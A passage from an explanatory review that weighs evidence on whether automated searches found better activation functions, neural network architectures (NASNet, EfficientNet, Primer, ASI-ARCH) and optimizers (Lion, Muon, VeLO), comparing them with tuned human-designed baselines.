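Bingham and Miikkulainen's largest gain came on a fourth network, which has no skip connections or normalization layers. The best evolved function raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.5% to 92.8%. The function is α · ReLU(β · |ReLU(γx)|), which for positive α, β and γ simplifies to ReLU multiplied by a trainable number. So the search probably improved how the network's signals are scaled, rather than the function's shape, much as doubling ReLU can make up for a learning rate that is too low.

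Tailored functions also did less well against ReLU in bigger versions of the same networks. Their lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.2 in a larger Wide ResNet and from 1.2 to 0.8 in a deeper ResNet-v2. In a deeper ResNet-v1, ReLU was 0.4 points ahead.

Other searches provide more evidence for tailoring functions to a network and dataset, though with few baselines. Bingham and colleagues applied a function evolved for one network and dataset to another pair, where it reached 72.1%, compared with 71.1% for Swish. A new search on the second pair found a function that reached 72.6%. In *Task-Specific Activation Functions for Neuroevolution using Grammatical Evolution*, Winter and Teahan (2025) evolved functions for particular networks and two-class datasets. These functions improved on ReLU by 2.4% to 9.4% in F1-score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

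Tailoring might matter most for tasks with an unusual structure, such as parity, which means checking whether an odd number of inputs are 1. *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) cites earlier work in which oscillating activation functions scored 100% on parity and monotonic ones 0%. The paper's explanation, that monotonic functions cannot produce the alternating answers, is too strong. A sine wave makes the task much easier, but ReLU is monotonic and can also solve it. With two inputs, ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1) gives the right answer every time.

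Some activation functions that seem tailored to one network also improve others. In 2023, Bingham and Miikkulainen transferred the nine best functions from their later, guided searches to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and eight beat ReLU's 76.6% accuracy. The best, at 77.8%, came from a search on a very different network. The second best, at 77.7%, was Swish divided by about 1.05, so plain Swish would probably have done about as well.

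### Searches led by language models

The searches so far could only combine functions from a list that people wrote. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) instead used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system in which language models rewrite the code of promising candidates. The search started from ReLU, and candidates could be any Python function within a compute limit.

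They also changed the goal to finding functions that help a network handle data unlike its training data. Tiny networks learned mathematical curves on one range of inputs, such as 0 to 0.5, and the score was their error on a different range, such as 0.5 to 1.

The search usually began by rediscovering known functions such as Swish and GELU. This means less than it did in 2017, because the language models had almost certainly learned about both functions from their training data. It then moved on to combinations, including one called GELU-Sinc:

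f(x) = GELU(x) · (1 + sin(πx)/(2πx)).

The factor in brackets is close to 1.5 near zero, exactly 1 at x = 1, and about 0.9 at x = 1.5, after which the ripples fade. According to comments in the code, an earlier version multiplied GELU by the wave directly, which flipped the sign of some positive inputs and squashed large ones. The revision fixed both problems. A random mutation could have produced the same change, but not in order to fix those problems. Vitvitskyi and colleagues warn that the models' explanations can be questionable.

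Later candidates used statistics of the whole batch and scored far better on the curves. One of them, called Turbulent, had less than a third of ReLU's test error. The researchers then trained standard networks from scratch on four tasks that the search had not used (scores out of 100):

| Task | ReLU | GELU | GELU-Sinc | Turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet | 73.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 61.0 |
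| Running algorithms on longer inputs | 86.2 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Predicting which molecules block HIV | 75.6 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 75.5 |

Turbulent had exploited quirks of the small curve-fitting problems. GELU-Sinc did best on the last two tasks, which both test networks on data unlike their training data, so the search seems to have roughly met its goal. On ImageNet, however, GELU-Sinc's lead over ReLU was less than half of GELU's. The paper reports no repeated runs, and GELU-Sinc was singled out after several candidates had been tested on these same tasks. Its gains over GELU were only one or two points, so luck could explain a good part of them.

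### Which standards do these components meet?

Each of these designs beats a default such as ReLU in at least some networks. They differ more on the second and third standards:

| Component | Beats a tuned baseline? | Keeps its lead elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | Yes against ReLU, with three learning rates each; about level with the best older function | Mostly: larger image networks and, with β = 1, translation |
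| EvoNorm-B0 | Not tested with tuning; slightly ahead of batch norm with Swish on average | Yes for locating objects; mixed for generating images |
| Functions evolved for one network | Clearly ahead of the hand-made functions on one network of three, without full tuning | Partly; ReLU overtakes one of them in a deeper network |
| GELU-Sinc | Not tested with tuning or repeated runs | Ahead of GELU on two tasks of four, behind on ImageNet |

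Swish is the only one of these in wide use, mainly inside SwiGLU, a gated layer in many current language models. But Primer, a 2021 architecture search, also produced a simple activation function, squared ReLU.

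## Has search found better architectures?

Between 2016 and 2019, programs designed several of the world's most accurate image classifiers. Google researchers ran the searches, some of which took thousands of GPU-days. People later designed the architectures that replaced these classifiers. Critics also showed that picking architectures at random from the same search spaces worked nearly as well as some of the search methods.

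### Four image-classifier searches

Zoph and Le's 2016 controller chose the size and number of each layer's filters and where to put skip connections. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. The best resulting network misclassified 3.65% of CIFAR-10 test images. Zoph and Le compared this with 3.74% for DenseNet, a human-designed network, but a newer DenseNet had already reached 3.46% with about two-thirds as many parameters as their network. They did not consider the newer one an exact comparison because it saved parameters with a technique they had not used. They also did some of the designing themselves, as the controller's network had an error rate of 4.47% and reached 3.65% only after they added 40 filters to every layer.

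The same method designed a recurrent cell, a unit that reads text one word at a time while updating a memory. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with a previous best of 66.0. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.) Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, then tuned both this cell and the LSTM, a human-designed cell from 1997, with the same automatic tuner and found that the LSTM performed better.

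Searching for whole networks took so much computation that Zoph and colleagues next searched for a cell, a small group of layers, and stacked copies of it by hand. The controller built each cell from five blocks. For each block it picked two earlier outputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The researchers chose the 13 available operations because published networks often used them. The search ran on CIFAR-10 and took four days on 500 GPUs. NASNet, a network built with more copies of the cell, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet. This beat the best published human design, which had reached 81.5%, and matched SENet, a human design that was still unpublished. NASNet needed 44% fewer multiplications than SENet.

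Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolutionary search to design the same kind of cell. The program kept 100 networks and chose each parent by drawing 25 at random and taking the most accurate. Each new network replaced the oldest rather than the worst. This reduces the selection effect, because a network that scored well by luck is soon removed, and its design survives only if its descendants also train well.

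One such search took 450 GPUs about seven days. The best network it found, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% accuracy at roughly NASNet's size and 83.9% after the researchers enlarged it to 469 million parameters. They described it as the first evolved classifier to surpass human designs, but their comparison left out the human-designed SENet, whose developers had used a different version of ImageNet. SENet reached 82.7%, about the same as the smaller AmoebaNet-A. The larger version is more accurate than SENet but needs more than twice as much computation.

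Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, got a much clearer result. Their search produced only a small network, B0, and scored each candidate by

accuracy × (cost / target cost)^(−0.07).

A candidate that used twice the target computation therefore needed about 5% higher accuracy, in relative terms, to score the same. Tan and Le then enlarged B0 with a rule they devised themselves. Each step multiplies the number of layers by 1.2, their width by 1.1 and the image's height and width by 1.15, which roughly doubles the computation. The largest version, B7, reached 84.3% accuracy with 66 million parameters, while an enlarged AmoebaNet had needed 557 million to do the same. A middle version, B4, was slightly more accurate than SENet with a tenth of the computation.

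The scaling rule can't explain all of this. When Tan and Le applied it to MobileNetV2, a human-designed network for phones, they got 77.4% accuracy with 1.3 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-B2 reached 80.1% with 1.0 billion. Some of that difference probably comes from training, since Tan and Le also credit settings customised for EfficientNet. Some of those settings were machine-made too, including the Swish activation function and AutoAugment, a set of image distortions found by another automated search.

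| Search | What the program chose | Computing used | Best result | Best human design at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | Filters and skip connections | 22,400 GPU-days | 3.65% error, CIFAR-10 | 3.46% error (DenseNet) |
| NASNet, 2017 | Two kinds of cell | 2,000 GPU-days | 82.7% accuracy, ImageNet | 82.7% (SENet) |
| AmoebaNet, 2018 | Two kinds of cell | 3,150 GPU-days | 83.9% accuracy, ImageNet | 82.7% (SENet) |
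| EfficientNet, 2019 | The small network B0 | Not reported | 84.3% accuracy, ImageNet | 82.7% (SENet) |

Published figures for search time differ somewhat. A 2023 survey, *Insights from 1000 Papers*, gives two weeks for Zoph and Le's search, and *SNAS* (2018) lists 1,800 GPU-days for NASNet.

### The human designs that replaced them

EfficientNet's lead over older human designs shrank once people trained those designs better. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) combined modern training methods with a new scaling rule and a few small changes to ResNet, a human design from 2015. The resulting networks matched EfficientNet's accuracy on ImageNet and trained 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's AI chips.

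*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a human-designed alternative, the vision transformer, which cuts each picture into patches and processes them with a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. After pretraining on about 300 million extra images, it reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The best EfficientNet, which also used extra images, reached about 88.5% but took several times as much computation to train.

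Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) then modernised the convolutional network by hand in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They started with ResNet-50, which had 76.1% accuracy. A newer training recipe alone raised accuracy to 78.8%, a gain larger than the gap between many rival architectures. Design changes, many borrowed from vision transformers, further raised it to 82.0%.

### Random choice within the same space

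People had built the search spaces of all these programs from parts that already worked. *MnasNet* (2018), which supplied EfficientNet's search space, directly measured how much the space matters by keeping NASNet's controller and changing only the space. In searches for a fast phone network, the best network from NASNet's space reached 72.0% accuracy and took 100 milliseconds per image, while the best from the new space reached 75.2% and took 78 milliseconds.

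The new search space was built around MobileNetV2. In each part of the network, the controller could add or remove one layer or change the width by a quarter, and it chose among a few types of layer. Within these limits, the best network it found still differed from earlier phone networks, mixing 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters where they had used only 3 × 3. Versions with a single type of layer throughout were slower or less accurate.

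Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the search method itself contributes. They used the search space of DARTS, a 2018 method that had cut the compute needed for a search to a few GPU-days. DARTS trains one large network that contains every option. It gives each option a weight, trains these weights by gradient descent, and keeps the options with the largest weights.

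Li and Talwalkar replaced that choice with random selection, picking an architecture at each training step and updating only the parts of the large network that it used. They then scored random architectures using those shared parts and trained the best one from scratch with DARTS's procedure. Its average error on CIFAR-10 was 2.85%, compared with the 2.76% reported for DARTS. On Penn Treebank, the random method reached a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS reached 55.7.

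This baseline still benefits from picking the best of many random candidates. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2020) removed that advantage as well in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*. They ran eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method they also drew random architectures from its search space, trained them with the same recipe as the search's winners, and calculated

improvement = 100 × (search accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy,

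where random accuracy is the average over the random architectures. If a search reaches 97.5% and random architectures average 97.0%, the improvement is 0.52%. On CIFAR-10 every improvement was below 1%, and many methods did not clearly beat the average random architecture. Changes to the training recipe, such as longer training and stronger image distortions, moved accuracy by more than three points.

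These tests change how to read a comparison with an older human design. Suppose the older network scores 94%, a random architecture from the search space scores 97% with a modern training recipe, and the architecture found by the search scores 97.5% with the same recipe. The search accounts for only half a point of the 3.5-point lead over the human design. The other three points come from the recipe and from the operations and overall layout that people put into the search space.

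Search beat random choice in the largest controlled comparisons. Zoph and colleagues gave random search and reinforcement learning the same computing budget. After brief training, the best network from random search was just over one percentage point less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best from reinforcement learning. They took this small gap as a sign that their search space was well constructed. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, training 20,000 networks per run, and random search came last.

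Random choice is a strong baseline only where people have already removed most of the bad options. In the more open EvoNorm space, random layers never beat the human baseline, but evolved ones did. So the search method seems to contribute more as people leave more of the design open, though the search also becomes harder.

Defenders of automated search can add that random search is still automated, since nobody chose the winning connections by hand. This supports the claim that programs can produce good architectures, but it is weak evidence that they find designs people miss, because random search's success implies that good designs were common in a search space people had already chosen.

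### Primer and squared ReLU

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) left more of the design open. Its program edited the code that defines a transformer, instead of choosing among ready-made layers. The program could insert, delete or alter instructions, each of which was a basic operation such as an addition, a multiplication or a maximum.

The search began with a population of copies of the ordinary transformer, and evolution worked much as it had for AmoebaNet. Each candidate trained as a small language model for a fixed time, and its score was its validation loss. A change that slowed training therefore had to improve learning enough to make up for the lost steps.

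Two changes produced most of the gain. One replaced the activation function with squared ReLU:

f(x) = max(x, 0)².

An input of 2 becomes 4, 0.5 becomes 0.25, and negative inputs still become 0. The other change was to attention, the part of a transformer that lets each word draw on earlier ones. Attention first multiplies each word's numbers by three tables of weights, which produces a query, a key and a value. Comparing queries with keys determines how much of each value to use. Primer adds a small convolution after these three projections, which mixes each number with the corresponding numbers from the two preceding words:

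yₜ = a·xₜ + b·xₜ₋₁ + c·xₜ₋₂.

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the values are 4 for the current word, 2 for the one before and 1 for the one before that, the weighted sum is 2.8. The value used for each word in the comparison therefore includes some information about its neighbours.

At 500 million parameters, Primer matched the quality of T5, an established transformer design, with about a quarter of the training computation. In a 1.9-billion-parameter model similar to one of the smaller GPT-3 models, it needed about a third of the computation to match an ordinary transformer on tasks with a single worked example. The researchers did not retune the existing settings for Primer, so tuning did not give it an advantage. These savings are much larger than those from the activation functions in the previous section, and they come from language models, the kind of network that now matters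 most. But many modifications to transformers have lost their advantage when other groups retested them.

Squared ReLU is also close to something that people had already designed. A gated layer called ReGLU, published in 2020, multiplies two versions of its input, each with its own weights u and v, after passing one of them through ReLU:

ReLU(ux) · vx.

If u and v are equal, this is ReLU(ux)². The search thus found a less compute-intensive special case of a human design. Some later language models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, have adopted it.

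### ASI-ARCH

Language models can write new layers without choosing from a fixed list of operations. ASI-ARCH, a system described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used language models to design linear attention layers. Standard attention compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead, so the work only doubles.

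The system started from DeltaNet, a human-designed linear attention model. One agent proposed a design and wrote its code, drawing on earlier results and on notes from about 100 research papers. Other agents repaired failed runs and analysed the results. Each candidate's score was the average of its improvement in loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of the design's quality. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

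| Stage | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 called state of the art |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | All 5 beat DeltaNet on average |

In the final comparison, the best design averaged 52.01 across 14 accuracy tests. DeltaNet averaged 51.04, and Mamba2, a strong human-designed rival, averaged 51.38. Xu and colleagues therefore say that their design improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did (0.97 points compared with 0.34).

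Xu and colleagues give no error bars for the comparison, and differences of this size could easily be noise. For example, Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed model introduced as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 6.6 points below it on a set of yes-or-no questions. That one test lowered Gated DeltaNet's overall average by almost half a point, about half of the best new design's lead.

The gains also shrank on unfamiliar tests. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests used to guide the search, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones. Xu and colleagues argue that the second figure rules out overfitting to the original tests, but the smaller gain is more consistent with some overfitting plus a small real improvement.

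The models in the comparison all trained on the same amount of text, but the finalists processed it 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. Given as much training time as the finalists, DeltaNet could have trained on more text and perhaps closed the gap. The comparison also has no ordinary transformer, so "state of the art" here means the best among a few linear-attention models and their relatives, at a small scale.

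The project's first title was the much bolder "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". *ASI-Arch*, a page by co-author Weixian Xu, keeps that title and claims the first scaling law for scientific breakthroughs. The evidence was that the number of successful designs grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. This would happen even if the system learned nothing, as long as a constant share of attempts beat a fixed baseline. Better evidence of learning is that the loss and benchmark scores of the top 50 designs kept improving during the search.

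Xu and colleagues also had the system summarise what its best designs had in common as rules, and apply them to three other model families. At 340 million parameters, the chosen variants gained 0.35, 0.14 and 2.05 points, with the largest gain in the family most similar to DeltaNet. A language model classified only 6.6% of the design elements in the system's 105 best architectures as original.

### Agents that write the search space

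AgentNAS, the system in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, uses a language model for the job that Li and Talwalkar's critique credited to people. The model analyzes the data, proposes networks and reads the results of short training runs. When its networks stop improving, it divides the best one into slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional evolutionary search then looks for the best combination, which might replace a whole stage of the network or add a normalization layer between two stages. Each part of the process tests at most 160 networks.

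Jeong, Kim and Kim tested their system, AgentNAS, on 17 tasks, ranging from classifying satellite data to predicting the results of chess games. It beat the published baselines on 11, including some designed by specialists. The language model's initial network already beat the baselines on 10, so the search added only one more win. The search also cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7% on a task with images projected onto a sphere, but it made the results slightly worse on two others.

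These comparisons are encouraging for machine design, but the baselines weren't tuned. The researchers took the baseline scores from earlier papers, while the agent chose a new training recipe for each task. However, they report that most of the gain in separate tests came from the architecture. The main results are from single runs. On seven of the tasks, the researchers didn't tell the agent what the data was about, though it worked this out for the chess task. The best of six older search methods still did better than the agent on four of those seven.

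In *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, Loo and Braga-Neto (2026) ran a control similar to Li and Talwalkar's, but for language models. Their language-model agents combined five types of block into networks that solve physics equations. The researchers then replaced the language model with simple numerical rules and gave both versions the same number of candidates to train. Across five problems, with three runs each, they found no measurable difference in accuracy, and the version with the language model took two to four times as long. However, the language model was small and could only choose among existing blocks. A stronger model that writes its own code has more room to beat simple rules.

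### Changing a network while it trains

All the searches so far choose an architecture before the final training run. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that changes the architecture during the run. The agent inspects the network's internal values, looks for what the network is failing to learn, and writes short programs to help. It inserts these as "code layers", and ordinary training then adjusts how much the network relies on them. One such layer computes gradients of the network's internal values as the network produces an answer, and uses them to correct that answer.

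The company, doubleAI, tested this on CLRS-Text, a collection of written problems based on classical algorithms such as sorting. A transformer learned to solve problems of the sizes it trained on but failed at sizes in between, even after training for twice as long. Code layers raised its accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%. This gain is far bigger than any other in this section, but the task suits the method unusually well. Unlike most of what a language model learns, sorting can be done by a program that works on a list of any length, so an agent that can write that program has already solved the problem the transformer failed at.

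In another experiment, doubleAI compared layers that the agent added during training with the same layers present from the start, and found that the timing mattered. If this holds more widely, a search that trains every candidate from scratch will overlook some useful designs.

The company also used a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as the agent working on itself. With a code layer that reads the model's internal values, its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a seven-point gain there would mean about two more correct answers.

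## Has search found better optimizers?

The best-known optimizer from an automated search is Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023. Lion needs less memory than AdamW and beat it on many image tasks, but in later tests on language models it did no better than a well-tuned AdamW. People designed Muon, the strongest recent rival to AdamW. In 2026, AI agents found variants of Muon that did slightly better than the original in small tests.

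### The search behind Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) treated each candidate optimizer as a short program. The program takes the network's weights, their gradients and the learning rate, and returns the amount to subtract from each weight. It can keep two numbers per weight between steps, as AdamW does with its running averages m and v. Each line applies one of 45 mathematical functions to variables or constants, and a program can have any number of lines.

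Good programs are very rare in this space. Chen and colleagues tested more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was still much worse than AdamW. So they started the evolutionary search from AdamW, with a population of 1,000. The search worked much like Primer's, and each change inserted a random line, deleted a line or altered one of a line's inputs.

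The search kept lines of code that had no effect on the result, because a later change could put them to use. By the end of a run, these lines made up about 70% of the total. The search also detected programs that computed the same thing, so it only had to test 20,000 to 30,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in each run.

Each test trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips. A program could have scored well just by using better constants than AdamW, such as a better learning rate. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran another evolutionary search that could change only AdamW's constants, with four times as much computing. The full search still did clearly better, so its improvement did not come from better constants alone.

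The models Chen and colleagues cared most about could take over 10,000 times as much computing as these tests. In many runs, scores on the small tasks kept rising after performance on a larger task had started to fall. So they tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the original moved on to one a hundred times larger, and so on. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

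### From the winning program to Lion

People produced Lion by simplifying the program that came out of the funnel. That program contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and several constants such as 0.899 and 1.109. They deleted the hyperbolic cosine because the next step overwrote its result, and the arcsine because removing it did no harm.

Three other lines squared a number m, took the square root, and divided m by the result. This gives the sign of m, which is 1 if m is positive and −1 if it is negative. These lines look like a remnant of AdamW, which divides m by √v. The search had replaced v with m², which left the second stored number free for something else.

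The program used it to keep a longer memory of past gradients, and Chen and colleagues found that they could do this with a single running average. They also rounded its constant. The program's own constants imply that the average keeps about 99.7% of its old value at each step, whereas Lion's default is 99%. The final update is

c = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

θ ← θ − η·(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂·m + (1 − β₂)·g

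where θ is a weight, g its gradient, m the running average, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. By default β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99.

This example follows two weights through one step, ignoring weight decay. The first weight's recent gradients have all been close to 4, while the second's have been tiny and have kept changing sign.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Running average, m | 4 | 0.002 |
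| New gradient, g | 5 | −0.008 |
| c = 0.9m + 0.1g | 4.1 | 0.001 |
| Typical size of recent gradients, √v | 4.1 | 0.01 |
| Lion subtracts η · sign(c) | η | η |
| Adam subtracts η · c/√v | η | 0.1η |

Lion moves both weights by the same amount, although one value of c is 4,100 times the other. Adam also corrects for the overall size of the gradients, so it would move both weights equally if their gradients were steady. But unlike Lion, Adam takes a shorter step when a weight's gradients keep changing direction.

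Because Lion always takes a full-sized step, it needs a lower learning rate. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the rate is a tenth of AdamW's, and weight decay is ten times higher to compensate. Lion also stores one running average instead of AdamW's two. *Navigating LLM Valley* estimates that each average takes about 4 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

### How new was Lion?

Riedmiller and Braun had already used signs in this way in 1993, and in 2018 Bernstein and colleagues introduced signSGD, which reduces the data that machines must exchange when they train a model together. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, c equals the new m, and Lion becomes signSGD with momentum (a running average of gradients) and weight decay.

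So the new part of Lion is its two different constants. Even this has a precedent in Nesterov momentum, a 1983 technique that also gives extra weight to the latest gradient, but Nesterov momentum usually uses the same constant for the memory and the extra weight. With a constant of 0.99, the latest gradient would make up about 2% of the update, compared with 10% in Lion.

Using two different constants improved Lion's accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet, Lion reached 79.5% and AdamW 78.9%. With both constants set to 0.9, or both to 0.99, the sign-based method reached only 78.2%. A person could easily have tried two different constants, but the search did so first. PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers from a 2017 search, reached only 77.4% in the same test.

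The search probably couldn't have found something very different. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favoured methods similar to existing ones and lacked the functions needed for advanced second-order methods, which use information about how the gradient itself changes. The search space could not express Shampoo, for example, a human design from 2018 in the line of work that led to Muon.

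A much smaller search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025), also produced a rule that uses signs. The rule adds a sign term to Adam's usual update and scored 0.697 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.647 for Adam. Marfinetz takes this as independent evidence for sign-based updates, but the search started with the sign as one of only seven terms it could combine. The result also comes from a single search on small networks, with no comparison to Lion.

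### Gains in the original tests

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both Lion and the optimizers they compared it with, which is more than the activation-function and architecture searches usually did. The table shows some of their results as percentages. The last two rows compare Lion with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, and the other rows compare it with AdamW.

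| Test | Existing optimizer | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.48 | 77.44 |
| The same, with strong image distortions during training | 80.12 | 80.77 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.34 | 76.45 |
| ImageNet without training on its labels (BASIC-L) | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Language understanding, 7.5-billion-parameter model | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The BASIC-L result beat the previous best by two points. Lion also needed less than half as many steps as AdamW to train an image generator to the same quality. Google later used Lion to train its model for predicting clicks on search advertisements.

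Lion's advantage depended on the training setup and the model. It grew with batch size, the number of examples used for each step. Averaging over more examples makes the gradient less noisy, so its sign is more reliable. In one test, AdamW worked best with batches of 256 images and Lion with 4,096. Stronger image distortions reduced Lion's gain from two points to less than one, and there was hardly any gain on ResNet-50.

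The results for language models were mixed even in the original paper. On a collection of books, Lion trained a 731-million-parameter model to the same quality as AdamW in half the time. But on a much larger collection of text, models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters had the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor, though the Lion models scored slightly higher on tasks with a single worked example. Chen and colleagues regard perplexity as arguably the more reliable measure, and they suggest that optimizers differ less on large, high-quality datasets.

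### Later comparisons with tuned baselines

Two independent benchmarks published in 2025 support this more modest view of Lion. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately and found that, on language models, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but fell further behind as models grew. Their batches had at least 400,000 tokens, so small batches can't explain the result.

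*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 optimizers by training about 2,900 models. At 124 million parameters, Lion did badly with batches of 16,000 tokens but roughly matched AdamW with batches of 262,000. With a longer warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate gradually rises, Lion could beat AdamW. But at 720 million parameters it was behind again, despite batches of a million tokens and a retuned learning rate.

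Lion beats a tuned baseline on many image tasks but has no reliable advantage on language models, apart from using less memory. It was the only optimizer from an automated search in either benchmark. Human designs ranked highest in both, partly because there were many more of them.

### Muon, a human design

Keller Jordan and colleagues designed Muon to update a layer's weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of the gradients, makes that average approximately orthogonal, and subtracts the result from the weights.

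Multiplying by a table of numbers stretches some inputs more than others, and an orthogonal table stretches them all equally. Suppose the running average M has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that it stretches one direction ten times as much as the other. If the optimizer subtracted a multiple of M, almost all of the change would be in the first direction. Muon evens this out. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √101, which leaves 0.995 and 0.0995 on the diagonal. It then repeats a calculation called a Newton–Schulz iteration five times:

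X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X.

In this example, each number s on the diagonal simply becomes 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵:

| Iteration | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.995 | 0.0995 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The numbers don't settle at exactly 1, but they end up almost equal, and the learning rate can make up for the overall size.

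Taking signs, as Lion does, would also have made these two numbers equal. The methods differ when the rest of the table isn't zero. For a table with rows (5, 5) and (5, 4), the signs are all 1, while the exactly orthogonal version has rows of about (0.1, 1.0) and (1.0, −0.1). The orthogonal version gives the small difference between the rows as much weight as what they share, while taking signs erases that difference.

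Muon needs fewer training examples than AdamW, but each step takes longer. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on small language and image models, with five random starts each. With equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 comparisons. With equal training time, Muon did better on images, but AdamW was 3–7% better on language, measured by average loss over the whole run. Muon's updates took more than half of the training time, although Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can reduce the extra work to under 10%.

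It is less clear how much Muon helps large models. Wen and colleagues measured only a small speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, and at that size Muon no longer improved benchmark scores. A curve they fitted to their results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. However, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon trained a 72-billion-parameter model to a lower loss than AdamW, using batches twice as large. AdamW became unstable as batches grew. Large batches let developers spread training over more machines, so Muon's ability to use them is a practical advantage that a comparison at smaller batch sizes would miss.

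Some newer human-designed optimizers build on Lion. *OLion* (2026) combines elements of Lion and Muon and reports a lower loss than either on models with up to 7 billion parameters, though it used mostly default settings for Muon and AdamW.

### Optimizers that are neural networks

Another approach is to train a neural network to be the optimizer. The largest attempt was *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), also from Google. For every weight in the model being trained, VeLO runs a tiny network with two layers of four neurons, which takes in data such as the weight's recent gradients and outputs the change to make. A larger network for each table of weights sets the parameters of these tiny networks. It also takes in the loss and how much of the training is complete, so VeLO can change its behaviour as training goes on.

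To train VeLO, Metz and colleagues made small random changes to its parameters, used each version to train models from start to finish, and adjusted the parameters towards the versions that gave the lowest final loss. They repeated this on a very wide variety of small training problems. Training VeLO took about 4,000 chip-months, roughly forty times as many as the search for Lion, although the chips may have been of different types.

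On 83 test problems, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and about half of them more than four times as fast. It had no settings to tune, yet it usually also beat a variant of Adam tuned with 1,000 trials per problem. If these results had held for models in general, VeLO could have saved as much computing in later training runs as it took to create.

But the 83 problems were small and similar to those VeLO had trained on. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested it on four larger problems from an independent benchmark. They found that VeLO's results do depend on a setting, the number of training steps, which the user must state in advance. With one value, VeLO reached the target training loss in time for predicting clicks on advertisements but not for classifying molecules. With another value, it reached the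 target in time for classifying molecules but not for predicting clicks.

VeLO also wasn't consistently better than ordinary optimizers, even though Rezk and colleagues left those at their default settings. It had the lowest training loss on the molecules and the lowest validation loss on ImageNet, but its training loss on ImageNet was more than twice Adam's. It didn't reach the targets faster overall, either.

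This leaves little reason to use such an optimizer. It takes a lot of computation to create and may fail on problems unlike those it trained on, and a user can't easily inspect its rule to see why. Chen and colleagues gave similar reasons for searching for programs instead. Lion fits in a few lines of code, and people could remove the parts that did nothing.

### Agents that design optimizers

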